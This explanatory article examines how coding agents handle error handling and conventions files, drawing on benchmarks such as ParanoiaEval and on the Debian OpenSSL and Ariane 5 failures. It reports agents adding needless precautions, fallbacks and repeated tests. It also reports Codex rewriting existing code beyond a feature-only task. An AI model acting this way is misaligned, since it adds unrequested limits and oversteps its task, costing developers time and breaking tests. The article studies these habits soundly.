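*ParanoiaEval* tests whether agents recognize such facts. It has 200 pairs of programming tasks from 50 open-source projects, and the tasks in each pair differ in a single fact. In one pair, the agent has to replace an old expression with a Python method that exists only from version 3.10. In the first task, the project supports only Python 3.10 and later, so a fallback for older versions is useless. In the second, a note in the code mentions that a separate tool, still on Python 3.8, copies the file, so the fallback makes sense.

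Luo, Zhang and colleagues ran eight models three times on every variant, in Claude Code or Codex. Even when the decisive fact was visible, the share of runs with needless precautions ranged from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5. Averaged over the models, the fact halved the rate, from 48.4% to 24.2%. But when the fact was that somebody or something else already handled the risk, the rate barely changed, from 21.8% without the fact to 20.9% with it.

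That is the reason behind the crash rule and "let it crash", so agents may respond least to one of the most important justifications on the list. This may be partly because evidence that somebody else was responsible for a risk was mostly in the project's files, where an agent might overlook it, while users' decisions to accept a risk were in the instructions. If so, a team can help by writing "the supervisor restarts us" next to the rule. The benchmark can't confirm this, because Luo, Zhang and colleagues removed the projects' conventions files before the test.

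Only some of these precautions end up in the code, because the count also includes backups, requests for confirmation and repeated tests. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the points where a small model first took an excessive action in successful runs. At 316 of 317 such points, neither the excessive action nor the alternative changed the project. The agent was mostly rerunning tests.

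They also suggest why training leaves the habit in place. Developers of coding models commonly reward a model when its finished work passes the tests. Once the work is correct, submitting it and testing it again earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. If this is right, instructions should change the habit, and they do. When a task stated how much checking it needed, GPT-6.1 Sol exceeded that amount in 2.6% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 5.7%. When the task left the amount open, the models checked more than it called for in 64.0% and 78.5% of runs, respectively.

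*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) offers the best comparison of error handling in the code itself. It scanned 955 files attributed to AI tools and 955 matched files by people. The scanner reported 263 exception-handling failures in the AI files, about 40% more than the 185 in the human files. Typical examples are handlers that catch every kind of error and do nothing useful with it. Parris designed both the scanner and the theory it tests, and matched the files by language and size but not by what the software was for. However, the human files did worse on unsupervised background tasks, which makes it less likely that the scanner simply flags anything an AI wrote.

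Tests seldom reach this code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that tests missed 81% of the lines that agents' pull requests added inside Python `try` blocks. The figure for Java was 86%, though from only 43 lines. Tests also missed most other new Python code, including 63% of assignments. Agents seem to be producing a good deal of rarely executed error-handling code, which the Core Guidelines warn "is itself the source of many bugs".

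Developers rate work lower when it includes needless precautions, even if it is correct. For *ParanoiaEval*, twenty experienced developers rated 800 successful runs without knowing which model had produced them. Runs with needless precautions scored 1.27 points lower on a five-point scale, and the developers would have accepted 38% of them unchanged, compared with 78% of the other runs.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their agents

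Both companies have written instructions against the habit. *Claude Code System Prompt*, which a developer captured from Claude Code and published, includes the line "Don't add error handling, fallbacks, or validation for scenarios that can't happen." It also tells the model to trust internal code and to validate only at the system's boundaries, where input comes from users and outside services. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives customers nearly the same text and says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to over-engineer.

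For the shop's discount function from the previous section, this instruction sensibly puts the missing check in the nightly job, which is a boundary. But an agent can only tell what "can't happen" after looking at the function's callers.

The instruction may no longer be in use. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Shihipar reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Shihipar doesn't mention the line on error handling, but says that some old rules on comments were replaced with an instruction to write "code that reads like the surrounding code".

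That replacement supports house conventions well, since a model that matches its surroundings won't add `try/except` to a project that has none. The evidence for the removal is less reassuring. In *ParanoiaEval*, 92.7% of the runs with needless precautions still passed their tests, so an evaluation that scores only finished work would hardly register a change in this habit. Opus 5, one of the models that got the shorter prompt, also had the benchmark's highest rate of needless precautions, though nobody has shown that the two are connected.

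The prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* forbids broad `catch` blocks and "success-shaped fallbacks", and tells the model to pass errors on or make them visible. It also tells the model to follow the codebase's existing patterns and, "if you must diverge, state why". In a project with Google's rule, the agent should follow both instructions by passing the error on as a returned status, as the surrounding code does. OpenAI adds that it trained the model to adhere closely to AGENTS.md files, so a rule against exceptions in one of those files should carry extra weight.

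It is uncertain how much such prompts help over a long project. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents extend their own programs through a series of changing requirements. Prompts that asked for better code reduced redundant code at the start by up to about a third, but the programs then deteriorated as fast as without the prompts.

### Can an extra check do harm?

A developer might reasonably object that unnecessary protection adds only a few lines and may one day prevent a disaster. Whether it prevents one depends on what the code does after it finds a problem.

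Take a shop that keeps a running total of its sales in euros. Every night a job converts the day's orders and adds them to the total. An assistant has added a handler for missing exchange rates:

```python
def add_days_sales(ledger, orders, rates):
    for order in orders:
        try:
            ledger.total += order.amount * rates[order.currency]
        except KeyError:
            log.warning("no rate for %s", order.currency)
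    ledger.save()
```

The shop sells about €50,000 of goods a day, including €6,000 to customers who pay in Swiss francs. One night the bank's rate file arrives without the franc. The job skips those orders, logs warnings and saves a running total that is €6,000 too low. The franc is missing for two more nights before the bank repairs its file. The warnings then stop, but every later total is €18,000 too low. The figure looks plausible, so nobody may notice the error until someone compares the accounts with the bank statements, and the shop may have filed its taxes by then.

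Without the handler, the missing rate stops the job on the first night, before it reaches `ledger.save()`. The stored total stays at the previous evening's figure, which is out of date but correct. Somebody sees that the job failed, gets the missing rate and runs it again, and the shop has lost a morning's report. This assumes that somebody notices the failed job, which again depends on protection elsewhere.

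Parris's standard example of the problem is a function that tries to save some data and, if that fails, logs a warning and returns the status "ok". The calling code cannot detect that the data is gone.

The objection holds for a check that stops the program. Microsoft's *Modern C++ best practices for exceptions and error handling* recommends assertions for conditions that should always be true, and a redundant assertion does little harm. Continuing with partial results can also be right. If a shop's website can't load its list of recommended products, it should still show the rest of the page, because the missing list won't mislead anyone.

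In the ledger's case, an agent could check before the loop that every currency has a rate, and raise an error naming any that lack one. That error would be easier to diagnose than a bare `KeyError`, and the code would still follow a rule against `try/except`.

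## The Debian OpenSSL patch: damage from correcting unusual code

Google's style guide explains why the company's programmers may not use exceptions. A lot of working code breaks a general rule without any such explanation, and a programmer who corrects it can do serious damage. The best-known case comes from Debian, a free Linux system on which Ubuntu and many others are based. In 2006, its maintainer for OpenSSL, the encryption library that most Linux servers use, removed two lines because they triggered warnings in a debugging tool. For the next twenty months, Debian and Ubuntu machines generated keys that an attacker could guess.

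### What the two lines did

An encryption key is only as secure as the random numbers used to generate it. OpenSSL keeps a pool of data, mixes in unpredictable bytes called the *seed*, and calculates random-looking output from the pool. The seed comes mostly from the operating system's random source, `/dev/random`. The calculation is deterministic, so anyone who knows everything that went into the pool can work out the output.

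Programs use the pool through two functions. `RAND_add` mixes bytes into it, and `RAND_bytes` fills a buffer, a block of memory that the caller supplies, with random output. Cox (2008), in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, shows that both contained the same call:

```c
/* line 247, reached through RAND_add */
MD_Update(&m,buf,j);

/* line 467, reached through RAND_bytes */
#ifndef PURIFY
MD_Update(&m,buf,j); /* purify complains */
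#endif
```

`MD_Update` mixes the contents of `buf` into the pool. In `RAND_add`, `buf` holds the seed. In `RAND_bytes`, it is the caller's buffer, and OpenSSL mixed in whatever it already contained before overwriting it with output.

Programmers call such leftovers *uninitialized memory*. A program that reads them is usually faulty, because its behavior then depends on whatever used the memory before. Valgrind, a tool that monitors a program's memory as it runs, reports such reads. OpenSSL's developers read the leftovers on purpose because they thought the data might be unpredictable and couldn't make the pool worse. But once in the pool, the leftovers affected every random number, so anyone who ran Valgrind on a program that used OpenSSL got many warnings. A similar tool, Purify, gave the same warnings, and OpenSSL had a build option named after it that left out the call in `RAND_bytes`.

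The call in `RAND_add` could also cause warnings. Suppose OpenSSL tries to read 100 bytes from `/dev/random` and gets 32. It passes the whole 100-byte buffer to `RAND_add` but counts only 32 bytes as random. The other 68 may be uninitialized. Deleting the call keeps all 100 bytes out of the pool, including the 32 random ones.

`RAND_add` still added the declared 32 bytes to a running estimate of the pool's randomness. `RAND_bytes` returns an error when that estimate is too low, so this check, which might have caught the mistake, kept passing.

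*When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) explains that after the patch, the pool received the length of each seed but not its contents, along with the number of bytes requested and the process ID, a number the operating system gives each running program. The lengths are nearly the same every time a given program runs, so the process ID was the main source of variation. OpenSSL includes it because a process can split into two copies with identical pools, which would otherwise produce identical "random" numbers. Cox points out that this precaution hid the bug, because without it the output would have been completely predictable and somebody would probably have noticed much sooner.

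### How few keys were left

Linux systems of the time had at most 32,768 process IDs, or 2^15. A Debian machine could therefore generate only about that many different keys of a given type and size for SSH, the standard system for remote logins. For web servers' keys, Yilek and colleagues also had to allow for three kinds of processor and three ways in which OpenSSL's command-line tools treated a file of saved random data:

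*32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912 possible keys for each key size.*

They generated every possible key for each common size, which takes hours to days. Cryptographers usually estimate that a sound 2048-bit RSA key has about 112 bits of strength, meaning the best known attack takes around 2^112 steps. That is 2^97 times, or more than 10^29 times, as much work as trying 2^15 SSH keys. Choosing a longer key didn't help, because the number of possible keys stayed the same. The security firm NCC Group broke into a server in 20 minutes using the full list of 2048-bit keys, according to *More on Debian's OpenSSL bungle* (2008).

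The patch also exposed some keys that sound machines had generated. The signature method DSA needs a fresh secret number *k* for every signature. With private key *x*, message hash *H* and a public modulus *q*, a signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, where

*s = (H + x·r) / k (mod q), and therefore x = (s·k − H) / r (mod q).*

Anyone can see *r*, *s* and *H*. If *k* came from a short list, an attacker can calculate *x* for each candidate and check it against the public key. Weimer's Debian security advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (2008), therefore told users to treat every DSA key ever used for signing or logging in on an affected system as compromised.

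### From the patch to the clean-up

Debian's changelog for the package records the change on 4 May 2006. The change had no effect at first because, as Kinkhorst (2008) explains in *DSA 1571 vulnerability first introduced in 0.9.8c-1*, the maintainer had put the modified file where the compiler didn't use it. Debian closed the bug report anyway. The version of 17 September 2006 moved the file to the right place, and the keys became guessable.

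Debian disclosed the flaw, CVE-2008-0166, on 13 May 2008. Luciano Bello had found it by accident. According to a reader's comment under Cox's article, Bello needed many prime numbers and kept getting duplicates. The blog post *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is by someone who had run into the bug nearly a year earlier but hadn't reported it.

Installing a repaired OpenSSL did not fix existing keys, so administrators had to find and replace them. Some were on machines that had never run Debian, because users had copied their public keys there to log in. Edge's *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (2008) reports that Debian suspended key-based logins on its own servers and reset every password.

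Yilek and colleagues checked more than 50,000 web servers daily and found 751 with weak keys. Almost six months later, 30% of those servers still had weak keys. In 16 cases, a certificate authority, a company that vouches for a server's identity, had renewed a certificate for the same weak key. Heninger notes in *Random number generation done wrong* (2017) that 31,111 SSH servers still used a weak key in 2013.

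### The question on the mailing list

Debian's maintainer, Kurt Roeckx, had asked OpenSSL's developers before patching the code. Richard Kettlewell, a user, reported the Valgrind warnings in April 2006 and, according to Cox, proposed a correct fix. Roeckx saw that other paths through the code also produced warnings and found that they had `MD_Update` in common.

On 1 May, Roeckx wrote to the openssl-dev mailing list about debugging applications under Valgrind. The message included the two calls and their line numbers but not the names of the functions containing them. Roeckx proposed commenting out both calls, admitted having "no idea what effect this really has", and guessed that the pool might receive less randomness.

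Ulf Möller, who had an OpenSSL email address, answered the same day: "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." Another subscriber reported that OpenSSL built with the PURIFY option ran under Valgrind without warnings, and agreed that not using the uninitialized memory would help. The PURIFY option was a safe solution because it left `RAND_add` intact.

Roeckx took the answers as approval to change the package Debian shipped to everyone. Möller may have been thinking of a temporary change for debugging. Cox had read the exchange as about production code until a commenter pointed out that it could also be about debugging. Edge (2008), in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, thinks it probably wasn't clear that Roeckx was asking on Debian's behalf or would act on the answer.

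Ben Laurie of the OpenSSL team blamed Debian. Laurie (2008) wrote in *The perils of security tools* that if Debian had submitted the patch, the team "would have fallen about laughing" and then explained why it was a terrible idea. Laurie also considered the openssl-dev mailing list the wrong place to ask. But OpenSSL's website described the list as a place to discuss the library's development, and Edge couldn't find Laurie's preferred address in the documentation.

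Cox thinks a proper patch, showing the old and new file side by side, would probably have exposed the mistake. *The actual change* (Hudson, 2008) gives some reason to doubt this. Tim Hudson, who co-wrote the library from which OpenSSL grew, read the patch after the disclosure. He knew it contained a disastrous error but still missed the difference between the two calls at first. A patch shows only a few lines around each change, and here those lines looked much alike. The reviewers needed to know which function each call belonged to and what data passed through it.

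### Was OpenSSL at fault?

There is a good case that the real mistake was OpenSSL's. *Case study in risk management* (2008) argues that uninitialized memory is often all zeros or otherwise predictable, so OpenSSL accepted complex, undocumented code in return for almost no randomness. Cox calls the practice mostly "a combination of voodoo and wishful thinking". It also caused false warnings, which can hide real memory errors in security software. In the thread *Valgrind complaining about unitialized data* (2007) on OpenSSL's list, an IBM developer complained that the library was drowning one of the better debugging tools in spam.

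The criticism is right about the call in `RAND_bytes`. Debian kept that call out after the repair, and Roeckx (2013), in *Valgrind patch leftovers*, still saw nothing wrong with that. But the call that mattered was the one in `RAND_add`, and it did what the function is for, which is to put the seed into the pool. OpenSSL's obscure practice explains why a careful maintainer misjudged that call, but deleting it was still a mistake.

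A short comment on each call might have prevented the error. OpenSSL later added one, "DO NOT REMOVE THE FOLLOWING CALL", with a note that memory checkers might flag it. In the version that Maniscalco and Rowe (2010) discussed on the mailing list, the comment and the call were both inside the PURIFY switch, so turning on that option removed the call despite the comment. Maniscalco had to ask whether the option was secure. Like the crash rule in a conventions file, a prohibition without a reason leaves readers unable to tell when it applies.

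Reading uninitialized memory is nearly always a bug, and Valgrind correctly reported it, but the warning couldn't show what else depended on the code. Programmers use the term "Chesterton's fence" for the principle that people should find out why something was built before removing it. The name comes from the writer G. K. Chesterton's example of a reformer who wants to clear away a fence because he sees no use for it. The principle applies equally when an agent rewrites working code to match a conventions file.

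The argument is a reason to investigate unusual code, but not to keep all of it. Both calls had a reason, but the one in `RAND_bytes` was there only on the slim chance that it would add randomness, and Debian lost almost nothing by removing it.

### What an agent should do in the maintainer's place

Laurie advised, "never fix a bug you don't understand". *Thoughtfulness on the OpenSSL bug* (2008) objects that this is close to useless, because people often think they understand code when they don't. The objection seems even stronger for a language model, which can produce a fluent explanation of almost any line. So it is better for the agent to look for facts it can check.

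An agent should first check the callers. A search for `RAND_add` leads to the function that calls it with data read from `/dev/random`. This shows that the call supplies the seed, so the agent can look for a narrower fix, such as passing only the bytes the function read.

Next, the agent should test what the change does, and the existing tests are not enough. Since May 2006 Debian had set the package to stop building if OpenSSL's regression tests failed, but the patched version was still built and shipped. Cox couldn't think of a plausible test that would have caught the problem, because the output of any single process still looked random. But an agent that has traced the callers can design one by generating two keys with the process ID held constant. The keys differ with the original code and should be identical with the patch. After the disclosure, the security project Metasploit used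 the same method to generate the weak keys, by making the function that reports the process ID always return 1.

If the agent still proposes removing the call, it should ask someone who knows the code and show them the whole change. A useful message would have been: "This patch stops `RAND_add` from mixing the caller's data into the pool. Debian will ship it to all users. Where else does the seed get in?" Anyone who knew the library would have seen the problem at once.

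An agent working overnight may have nobody to ask. If it is still unsure, it should leave the code alone and report the warning and its findings in its final message. Developers who need Valgrind to run without these warnings can debug with the PURIFY build in the meantime. In Debian's case, the warnings would have kept annoying people, but that is a much smaller problem than having to replace every affected key.

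Most odd-looking code doesn't warrant this much work. Edge makes a similar distinction between packages, accepting that a distribution might let an ill-advised patch into a game but not into the software that protects other systems. An agent can make the same distinction within a project by investigating further when the code handles keys, passwords or permissions.

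## Ariane 5 and MISRA C: recording why a safety rule was set aside

OpenSSL's developers left no comment explaining their unusual calls. The engineers behind the guidance software of Europe's Ariane rockets also broke a general rule on purpose. They discussed and agreed on the decision, but the source code didn't mention their reason. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence because that reason no longer held. *Design by Contract*, by Jézéquel and Meyer, cites media reports that the loss was half a billion dollars and that the rocket was uninsured.

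### Seven variables, four protected

Ariane 5 had two inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and movement. Each had its own computer and sent its results to the rocket's main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. One unit was active, and the main computer would switch to the other if the active one failed. The units had identical hardware and ran identical software, which came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

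That software converted some 64-bit floating-point numbers to 16-bit integers, which run from −32,768 to 32,767. If a value is too large to fit, the conversion raises an exception. Programmers can prevent this by checking the range first, but every check takes processor time, and the project team wanted to keep the computer's load below 80%.

According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the engineers analysed every operation that might raise an exception and found seven variables that could overflow. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of the three was the horizontal bias, a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity.

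On Ariane 4 they were right, because the value couldn't reach the limit during the part of the flight when the software calculated it. But Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. Even if the highest value on Ariane 4 had been only a third of the limit, a fivefold increase would have taken it well past the limit.

Ariane 5 didn't need the calculation in flight. It belonged to a function that aligns the unit while the rocket is on the launch pad. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. That allowed a countdown interrupted in its last seconds to resume without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but the engineers kept the function so that both rockets would share the same software.

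### How the rocket failed

The board reconstructed the failure from flight data and from the two units, which searchers recovered near the launch site. Times are measured from the command to ignite the main engine.

1. At 36.7 seconds, about 30 seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias in the backup unit became too large for 16 bits. The conversion raised an exception, and the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required.
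2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit failed in the same way. The main computer had no working unit to switch to.
3. The active unit sent diagnostic data as it failed. The main computer read this as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
4. The rocket swerved until it was flying at more than 20 degrees to the airflow. At 39 seconds the boosters began to separate from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

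The shutdown rule resembles the crash rule, with the second unit as its compensating control. A backup protects against random hardware faults, because two units seldom break at the same moment, but not against a design error, because both units run the same code on the same measurements. Restarting wouldn't help either, because a unit can't easily work out its orientation again in mid-flight. Leaving the conversion unprotected therefore depended on the value staying small, since nothing else would save the rocket if it didn't.

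Project partners at several contractual levels had agreed to leave the variables unprotected. The board praised the completeness and traceability of the programme's documents, but found that the assumption behind the decision was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". It also found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to work out how large the unprotected variables could get. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it, though a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

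### How MISRA C handles deviations

The car industry has a formal procedure for such decisions. In the 1990s Ford and Land Rover found they were each writing guidelines for C, a language that lets programmers do many dangerous things. According to MISRA's *Frequently asked questions*, they agreed to publish one set through MISRA, an industry collaboration on safety-related software. The first edition of MISRA C appeared in 1998 and the current one in March 2025. Other industries also use it. Rozenau (2025) writes in *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges* that AI-generated code has to meet the same standard as human-written code.

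Each guideline belongs to one of three categories. The numbers below are from *MISRA C 2025*, a list by SciTools, which makes checking tools.

| Category | Can a project deviate? | Example | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Never | Don't read a local variable before setting it | 22 |
| Required | Yes, with an approved deviation record | Functions must not call themselves | 154 |
| Advisory | Yes, but it has to identify the violations | Avoid the comma operator | 47 |

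A project can make a guideline stricter, for example by treating a required one as mandatory. It can't relax a required or mandatory guideline, but it can switch off an advisory one if it documents why. The general rules can also go out of date. The software company Qt reports that the 2025 edition of MISRA C no longer expects programmers to follow the familiar rule of giving each function a single exit point.

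The required category is stricter than the user level in OpenAI's Model Spec, where an explicit instruction is enough to override a default. A MISRA project also has to justify the deviation in writing. MISRA (2020) expects a deviation record to include:

- the guideline and the circumstances in which breaking it is acceptable
- the reason, with enough background to explain it
- any risk assessment and precautions
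- a way to find every place in the code that uses the deviation

A designated technical authority must also consent to a deviation. Acceptable reasons are better overall code quality (which includes speed), access to hardware, and the use of code from outside the project. The developer's convenience isn't enough, and neither is a problem that a reasonable alternative would avoid. *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2021) sorts the guidelines by their main rationale, on the grounds that knowing why a guideline exists helps engineers choose between complying and deviating.

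MISRA's sample record, like the Ariane decision, is about processor time. In a vehicle project, the compiler turned a multiplication that followed the rules into a routine that took up to 100 processor cycles, when one would do. The delay put the vehicle's emissions target at risk. The record lists four alternatives, including a faster clock and a different processor, with the team's reasons for rejecting each. A team leader raised the record, and the engineering director approved it four weeks later.

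### A record for the Ariane variable

Ariane's engineers couldn't have used this scheme, because they wrote the software in Ada and MISRA C didn't exist yet. But the board's findings are detailed enough to fill in a record. The closest guideline is the required Directive 4.1, "Run-time failures shall be minimized", which covers arithmetic errors according to MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 Dir 4.1*.

| Field | Entry |
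|---|---|
| Rule | Directive 4.1: no range check when converting the horizontal bias to 16 bits |
| Scope | Alignment function, Ariane 4 flights only |
| Reason | Checking all seven variables would exceed the 80% load target |
| Evidence | Highest value on an Ariane 4 trajectory: *to be calculated* |
| Risk | On overflow the unit shuts down, and the backup does the same |
| Precaution | Recalculate the highest value for any new trajectory |
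| Approval | Name, position and date |

The scope field would have prompted a fresh check. MISRA ties compliance to a single project and treats code from an earlier project as *adopted code*, in which somebody must review every violation. An engineer moving the software to Ariane 5 would have found that the approval covered only Ariane 4, and that the precaution was to recalculate one number. The evidence field might have helped even earlier, because the engineers filling it in would have had to calculate the highest value from trajectory data, which nobody had done, as far as the board could tell.

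It is less certain that the record would have saved the rocket. Jézéquel and Meyer argue similarly for writing such assumptions into the code as assertions, conditions that a program can check as it runs. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, found no compelling evidence that assertions would have revealed this fault before the flight. This objection is strong because an assertion would have passed every test that used Ariane 4's trajectory, and if it had failed in flight, it could have stopped the unit just as the exception did. A deviation record is better in one respect, since somebody must approve it again for the new rocket before any test. But the partners who left the new trajectory out of the requirements might have approved it without doing the calculation.

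### The crash rule, written badly and well

A team can use the same fields in a conventions file. This is how the crash rule usually looks:

```markdown
- No try/except in service code; let the process crash.
```

Here is the same rule as a deviation:

```markdown
### Deviation: let services crash
- Rule: no try/except in `services/`. Let the process crash.
- Scope: `services/` only. Nothing restarts the scripts in `jobs/`,
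  so handle errors there as usual.
- Reason: systemd restarts a crashed service in a clean state. A caught
  error can leave it running on half-written data.
- Depends on: `Restart=always` in `deploy/orders.service`.
- Risk: requests in progress fail during a restart.
- Approved: H. Brandt, platform lead, 14 September 2026.
- Expires: if we stop deploying with systemd, or on 14 September 2027.
```

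The long version lets an agent check the deployment file for the setting that makes systemd restart the service, rather than having to guess whether a supervisor exists, as it would with the short version. The scope in the long version also keeps the agent from copying the habit into scripts that nothing restarts.

MISRA's sample record has no expiry field and hardly needs one, because the approval covers only one project. A conventions file can stay in a repository for years while the system around it changes, so the team has to write down when the rule stops applying. An event works better than a date for this, since Ariane's assumption would have held for as long as Ariane 4 flew and failed on Ariane 5's first flight. A review date is still useful for changes that nobody predicted. If that date has passed, the reason may still be valid, so the agent should check the deployment file and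 mention that the review is overdue.

The team can also turn the "depends on" line into an automated test that fails if someone removes the restart setting. This resembles Jézéquel and Meyer's idea but avoids Garlington's objection, because the test checks the real deployment file before the software runs.

A ten-line record for every rule would soon make a conventions file too long, so only rules that remove a protection should get one. MISRA leaves indentation and naming to a separate house style guide. The team can keep further background in another file, but the scope, reason and expiry belong next to the rule. They shouldn't go in an HTML comment, because Claude Code removes those before the file reaches the model.

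### When the paperwork becomes routine

Engineers who have to justify every deviation may start to fill in the forms without thinking. MISRA warns against treating compliance as a "tick-box" exercise at the end of a project, but its own sample record shows how easily this happens. The record's identifier is D_00102, but the comment in its sample code refers to R_00102. Its risk assessment is a single sentence to the effect that breaking the rule has "no consequences" in the circumstances described.

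MathWorks' *Deviations Rationale for MISRA C:2012 Compliance* uses almost the same sentence for a different rule. It may well be true there, since the record explains why the function calls have no lasting side effects. But a reader can't tell from the wording whether anyone assessed the risk or just copied the text.

MISRA adds to the temptation by publishing reusable *deviation permits*, which describe common situations where a violation can be justified. In *MISRA 2012 C Permits*, David (2021) had to remind a mailing list that these are a basis for deviations, not "pre-written deviations". Automated checks don't solve the problem, because a tool can confirm that documentation exists without showing that it's true. For example, the Xen Project's *Measures taken towards the minimization of Run-time failures in Xen* describes how this open-source system for running virtual machines limits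 errors such as overflow, and it's written in a format that a checking tool can match.

The Ariane board recommended that reviewers examine "the substance of arguments" instead of checking that somebody had carried out a verification. It also wanted justification documents to get the same attention as code. A coding agent should read a deviation record the same way. The stated reason is a claim about the system, and the agent should test it where it can. For the crash rule, the agent can do this every time by opening one file and looking for the restart setting. If the setting is there, the agent should follow the rule. If it is missing, the record does little to justify the rule, and the agent should tell the developer before writing code that depends on a restart.

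Some reasons are too vague to test. "For performance" could justify removing almost any check, so an agent should give it little more weight than no reason at all and look for the facts itself. The approval line is also hard to verify, although the file's edit history shows who added it. Agents now write many of the changes to conventions files, and a language model can produce a convincing record for any rule in seconds, so an agent that drafts a record should leave the approval line blank for a person to fill in.

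## Agents that follow outdated conventions files

A deviation record gives an agent something to check, but most rules have no comparable record. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found no stated reason for 74.0% of the instructions in popular open-source projects. Such a rule can outlive its purpose, as the decision behind Ariane 5's missing range check did. Often the only sign that a rule is outdated is in the code, because the team has changed how it works without updating the conventions file. In two 2026 experiments, agents nearly always followed the file when it conflicted with the code.

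### A file that requires print in a project that uses logging

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the conventions file required one practice and the existing code used another. For example, the file might require `print` for messages where the code uses Python's logging module. The conflicts covered 16 kinds of choice. Claude Code and Codex CLI each had to add a feature to every project four times, for 320 runs in total. In two of the four runs, an extra sentence in the developer's personal instruction file gave the existing code precedence. The harness loads this file in all of that developer's projects.

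| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Codex runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | None |
| Runs that passed the project's own tests | 89.4% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices followed the outdated file. The agents' mistake was not always a failure to notice. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and mostly followed the file anyway. (A separate Claude model judged this from the final replies alone, without knowing which agent or condition had produced them.)

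Claude Code's behavior is easy to defend, because the published rules of both OpenAI and Anthropic give an explicit instruction in the file more weight than a pattern in the code, and the developer learns about the conflict from the final message. But by then the new code already uses the old convention, so the developer has to read the message and ask for the work again. If the agent runs overnight and its changes go straight into a review queue, the warning may never reach anyone who knows which source is out of date.

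Codex CLI did more damage. In 20 of its 80 runs without the sentence, it rewrote existing code to match the file, though the task was only to add a feature. The project's tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. For instance, a test that looks for a log record fails once the code prints the message instead. Codex has a standing instruction that it "must obey" any AGENTS.md covering a file it touches. This may encourage these rewrites, since an agent could take the instruction to apply to old lines as well as new ones.

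Those 17 runs account for all the test failures, because 143 of 160 is 89.4%. So the tests passed whenever an agent left the old code alone and wrote only its own feature in the outdated style. A team that relies on its tests would notice the rewrites but would miss the more common problem of new features in the outdated style, which gradually leave the codebase with two ways of doing the same things.

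### Why the file wins

Xu and Wu attribute the result to how the two sources reach the model. The harness delivers the conventions file as an instruction, whereas the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to rank lower. The extra sentence about precedence tests part of this explanation. It raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%, but would have changed little if the agents had followed the file because they hadn't read the code or couldn't work out its conventions. The agents could identify and copy the code's conventions, but they needed an instruction that allowed them to.

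It is less clear that the type of message explains the result. The extra sentence was itself an instruction, so the result also fits the simpler explanation that agents follow the most relevant written rule and treat examples as a weaker guide, wherever either appears. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. In its experiment, the rules were in an ordinary project file, STYLE.md, next to code that contradicted some or all of them. The agents followed the written rules on every contested decision in all 39 trials, which covered three models in one harness and a fourth model in a second harness.

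An agent normally opens a file like STYLE.md with a tool, just as it opens the code, so the two would have had the same low authority. But the tasks also told the agents to reread the standard, which gave it the authority of the request. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the agents followed the standard over the code because of its authority, because it was prose, or because of the order in which they read things. Finding out would require presenting the same rule in different positions and forms while keeping the rest of the task fixed.

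Developers can change the behavior today with one sentence, so the explanation matters less to them. It might matter more to the companies that train the models, because a model that ranks sources only by message type needs different training from one that trusts prose over code.

### Money and configuration

Claude Code departed from the pattern in two of the 16 kinds of choice. It followed the file less than half the time when the conflict was about money or configuration.

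An example with money shows why these might be different. Suppose a shop's code stores every amount as a whole number of cents, so that €19.99 is 1999, while an outdated line in the conventions file says to use floating-point euros. An agent adds a function for refunds:

```python
# Existing code: amounts are whole cents
def credit(account, amount_cents):
    account.balance_cents += amount_cents

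# New code, following the outdated rule
def refund_amount(order):
    return order.total_cents / 100
```

For an order of €19.99, the new function returns 19.99. If another part of the program passes that number to `credit`, the customer gets about 20 cents. A more careful programmer would convert it back to cents first, but `int(19.99 * 100)` gives 1998, which leaves the customer one cent short. Binary floating-point numbers can't represent 19.99 exactly, so the product comes out as 1998.9999999999998 and `int` drops the fraction. Rounding would fix this case, but only if everyone who handles the value remembered to do it.

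The missing cent is a weakness of floating-point numbers. Mixing any two units would cause an error like the 20-cent refund, even if euros were the better choice, because the new function has to exchange values with the old ones. A `print` call next to a hundred logging calls is untidy, but both kinds of call still produce their messages. Inconsistent configuration, like inconsistent money units, can cause failures. If the existing code reads its settings from environment variables and a new feature looks for them in a file that nobody fills in, the feature won't work.

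This suggests that Claude Code gives the code more weight when ignoring it would break something, which would be sensible. Or models may have been trained on a lot of advice against storing money as floating-point numbers, and this safety default competes with the conventions file.

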